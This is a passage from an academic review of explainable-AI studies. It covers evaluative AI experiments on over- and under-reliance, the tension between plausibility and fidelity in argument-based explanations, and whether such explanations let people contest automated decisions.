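The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in their answers and whether those answers were right (1) or wrong (0). Over-reliance is how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance is how often they didn't follow it when it was right. The group given evidence for all prices had a significantly better Brier score than the other two groups and took no longer.

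Neither of the last two groups saw a recommendation, and their over-reliance was almost the same, so the drop from 73.9% seems to come from hiding the recommendation, not from showing evidence for every price. The extra evidence helped people recognise when the AI was right, which reduced under-reliance from 41.3% to 24.4%.

The improvement in the Brier score was small. Under the paper's formula, someone who considered all three prices equally likely and picked one at random would average about 0.22, better than any group's average. Participants were therefore overconfident even when they were given evidence for every price.

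The design also favoured the groups that relied less on the AI, because the researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had relied on it as much as they did, the group with recommendations would have answered at least 74% of the questions correctly, and the group with evidence for all prices at most 73%. Evaluative AI may therefore be most useful where the AI is often wrong, or where people want to decide for themselves for reasons other than accuracy.

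Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such improvement. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy, so each estimate mattered more than in most online studies. One group received no help, and three others received a recommendation, SHAP-based evidence for and against, or both. A fifth group, representing evaluative AI, had to click a button to see the evidence on either side.

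Evaluative AI did not significantly improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Le and colleagues showed evidence by default, used 6 features instead of 20, and had no group without any AI help. Kornowicz also found in a pretest that people did not understand evidence in bar charts like those in the house-price study, and so added text. But four estimates per person give a noisy measure of accuracy, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Miller's proposal still has a problem if people pay little attention to the evidence when they can choose what to see, since that choice is the point of the proposal.

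### Arguments that convince without being true of the model

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish an explanation's fidelity from its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with human judgement. They tested plausibility on clothing reviews by asking people whether each pattern was evidence for a positive or negative review. The correlation between these answers and the plain weights was 0.50 to 0.53. For the top-level arguments in the graph, it was 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the version of the graph and how the patterns were shown.

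This gain in plausibility did not reduce fidelity, because the graph reproduces the classifier's output exactly. But plausibility and fidelity can conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used "Posting", a word from message headers, as evidence that a message was about atheism. A faithful explanation has to include this reason, and people should find the explanation implausible, because that is how they discover the fault. Developers who select explanations for plausibility would tend to hide the faults that explanations are supposed to reveal.

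The substitution of features in the physician study carries this risk. If the network had relied mainly on a feature that the experts considered irrelevant, the attribution sentence would have named a more sensible one, and a physician could not have noticed the problem. The word "because" makes this worse by presenting the named features as the network's actual reasons. A justification built this way would explain the network poorly, even though it might be medically sound.

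Even an explanation that matches the model can persuade people of something false. For one house in the price experiment, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". All participants chose "medium", but the price was high. The evidence accurately reflected the model, which was wrong about this house. Presenting both sides protects people from such errors only if the stronger evidence favours the right answer.

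High trust ratings are therefore ambiguous for any explanation, including the news-topic graphs. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* acknowledges that people can come to trust a system because of explanations that are "convincing but somehow deceptive". A better measure would be whether trust rises when the prediction is right and falls when it is wrong. The news-topic study could not measure this because it used only high-confidence predictions.

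### Giving people something to dispute

Supporters of argument-form explanations often claim that these explanations let people contest decisions. For example, an applicant could dispute the statement "you missed three payments" by producing the receipts, and a graph would then show which conclusions depended on that statement.

The evidence for this claim consists mostly of proofs and examples. Freedman et al. and Russo et al. proved guarantees about what happens after a user makes a correction, but they did not show that ordinary people can find the faulty argument or that their corrections are usually right. The GDPR experts did not judge any argument graphs. No experiment in this section let people challenge a decision and then measured whether the decision improved.

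The closest evidence comes from a second house-price experiment, in which 95 other people explained their answers in writing. Some of those who saw a recommendation rejected it for a specific reason. One thought the AI had overlooked the age of a very old house, and another expected a poor location to lower the price. These people had seen only a list of feature scores, so people don't need an argument graph to raise such objections. A graph might still help them dispute how features combine, such as whether a high income should cancel missed payments, because a list has no entry for the combination.

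A successful objection also has to concern something the decision depended on. The third bank refuses anyone with a low income or missed payments. If an applicant has both on file and proves that the missed payments were a clerical error, the bank will still refuse the loan because of the low income. To contest the refusal effectively, the applicant needs to know every reason that was enough on its own for the bank to refuse.

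*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* raises the possibility that users could manipulate a classifier once they understand how it works. An applicant who learns that ten years in the same job counts against refusal might correct an outdated record, but might also invent a longer employment history. The number of decisions people reverse is therefore a poor measure of contestability unless researchers also check how many reversals were justified.
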